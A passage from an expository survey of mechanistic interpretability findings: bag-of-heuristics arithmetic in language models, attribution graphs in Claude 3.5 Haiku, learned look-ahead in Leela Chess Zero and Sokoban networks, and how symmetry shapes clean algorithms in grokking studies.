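A model that learns arithmetic from ordinary text may rely on many narrow rules instead of one general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found what they called a bag of heuristics in several language models, including two versions of Llama 3. A relatively small set of neurons accounted for most of the models' arithmetic, and each fired under a narrow condition, such as when one of the numbers or the result fell within a certain range.

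Suppose a model has to add 37 and 58, and two of its neurons respond to different features of the result. One fires for results between 90 and 99 and raises the scores of all those answers. The other fires for results ending in 5 and raises the scores of 85, 95 and 105. Neither neuron identifies the answer alone, but 95 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues found that unordered combinations of such rules explained most of the models' accuracy. This is similar to how BagNets tally cues in photographs, and it is evidence that a network can add without having learned a general algorithm for addition.

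Still, detecting that a result ends in 5 is harder than detecting a texture, because the network must already have combined the last digits of the two numbers, which is addition modulo 10. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic reported a similar division of labour in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. The model also used some of the same addition features in texts that did not explicitly ask for a sum.

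According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues (2026) found even broader reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Finding the month six months after August is modular addition, so this result is evidence that one component serves several tasks, evidence that InceptionV1 could not provide. The result need not contradict the bag-of-heuristics account, because the shared neurons could still implement many narrow rules.

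Lindsey and colleagues traced many other behaviours by replacing parts of the model with transcoders and drawing graphs of the connections between active features. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then led to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. Changing the intermediate variable, the state, therefore had the predicted effect, much as editing the dog-head circuit affected animals facing one way.

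"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts, so the share could differ for ordinary text. Even a successful graph showed only part of the mechanism. The method also took the attention patterns as given, so it did not explain why a head attended to one token rather than another.

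*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later study that includes attention, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and attention heads compare this count with the line width. The study gives a detailed account of a geometric algorithm in a widely used model, but the task is very narrow.

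### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

A game-playing network might also look ahead, because a good move depends on positions that have not yet occurred. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a separate search through possible moves, but the researchers tested the network alone, on puzzles in which the best move brings an advantage only later.

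"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes experiments on Leela Chess Zero that replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. The square to which the player would move on the following turn, after the opponent's reply, often had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. One attention head carried information from that future square to the square of the immediate move, and blocking this connection did more damage than blocking all of the head's other connections. A simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network favoured a single line of play.

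In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found more detailed plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is convolutional and learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. It processes the board several times before each move. The researchers could read from its activations which way the player would approach each square and which way it would push a box off it. Editing these activations made the player follow a different plan.

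The plans also became more accurate as the network did more processing. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed parts that did not work. Giving it extra time to process the board before it moved helped it solve more puzzles.

The variables in both results represent moves that nobody has made yet, which goes well beyond detecting a curve that is already in the picture. In chess, the variables also depend on what the opponent is likely to do. The editing experiments show that the networks use this information when they play.

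The curve circuit is still much better understood than the chess network's look-ahead. The chess study does not show whether the network compares several lines of play or follows only one, and it concentrated on positions where looking ahead should matter most. Its evidence comes mainly from activations, not from a complete reading of the weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) goes further for Sokoban. It identifies channels that represent a plan in each direction and convolution weights that extend the plan from square to square, much as tangent weights join short edges into a curve. This is strong evidence that a convolutional network can learn a planning algorithm, but there is much less evidence about how often retraining would produce the same one.

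### When do clean algorithms form?

The clearest algorithms appear in networks trained on tasks with an exact rule and a strong symmetry. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Moving one number three places always moves the answer three places, so a single circular arrangement of the numbers works for every sum. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) links the circular arrangements in trained networks to this symmetry.

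In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used symmetry to predict, before training, what a network would learn. For the rearrangements of five objects, they calculated that a network's embeddings, its internal codes for the inputs, needed only 16 of 120 dimensions. In twenty networks trained normally with different seeds, a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared size lay in the predicted dimensions, against 13.3% by chance. When they confined the embeddings to these dimensions from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150.

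They also confined the embeddings to dimensions that could not support a full solution. In one version of this test, ten networks with different seeds each got exactly 149 of 8,640 test pairs right, the number calculated in advance. Two equally small sets of dimensions could have worked, and all twenty normally trained networks favoured the same one. This comes closer to strong universality than Chughtai and colleagues' results do. But eight of the twenty networks had only 33% to 58% of their embeddings' squared size in the predicted dimensions and still generalised perfectly.

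A clean algorithm can also look messy to a researcher who uses the wrong mathematical tools. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to need every frequency, which suggested that their method was less readable than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so 2 × 6 equals 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained. Some unreadable neurons in vision networks might become clearer in the same way, but nobody knows the right ordering for photographs.

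Even when a task has exact rules, a network can memorise its training examples instead of learning those rules. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking did not occur without regularisation, which in the main network was a penalty on large weights. The penalty removed the memorised solution after the general one had formed. Language models learn arithmetic alongside many other tasks, and narrow rules may be good enough for the sums in their training text. Copying a repeated sequence also has a simple rule, but it is useful in almost any text, which may be why the attention heads involved form so regularly.

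A network that works with images can still learn a clean solution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in an image-generating network that received numbers as pictures. But in the version the researchers analysed, each number always had the same picture. Photographs vary much more, and Jeong and colleagues' predictions no longer worked when their network received its inputs through an ordinary encoder. The predictions are also undefined for tasks without an algebraic structure.

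Symmetry may help explain why the clearest circuits in InceptionV1 are in its early layers. A short curve remains a curve when rotated, so the same solution works at least approximately at every angle. Dog heads have left-right symmetry, but no comparable symmetry relates a dog to a car or a bridge. If symmetry makes circuits clean and repeatable, circuits for curves and textures should be more similar across networks than circuits for whole objects, even when the training images are equally varied.
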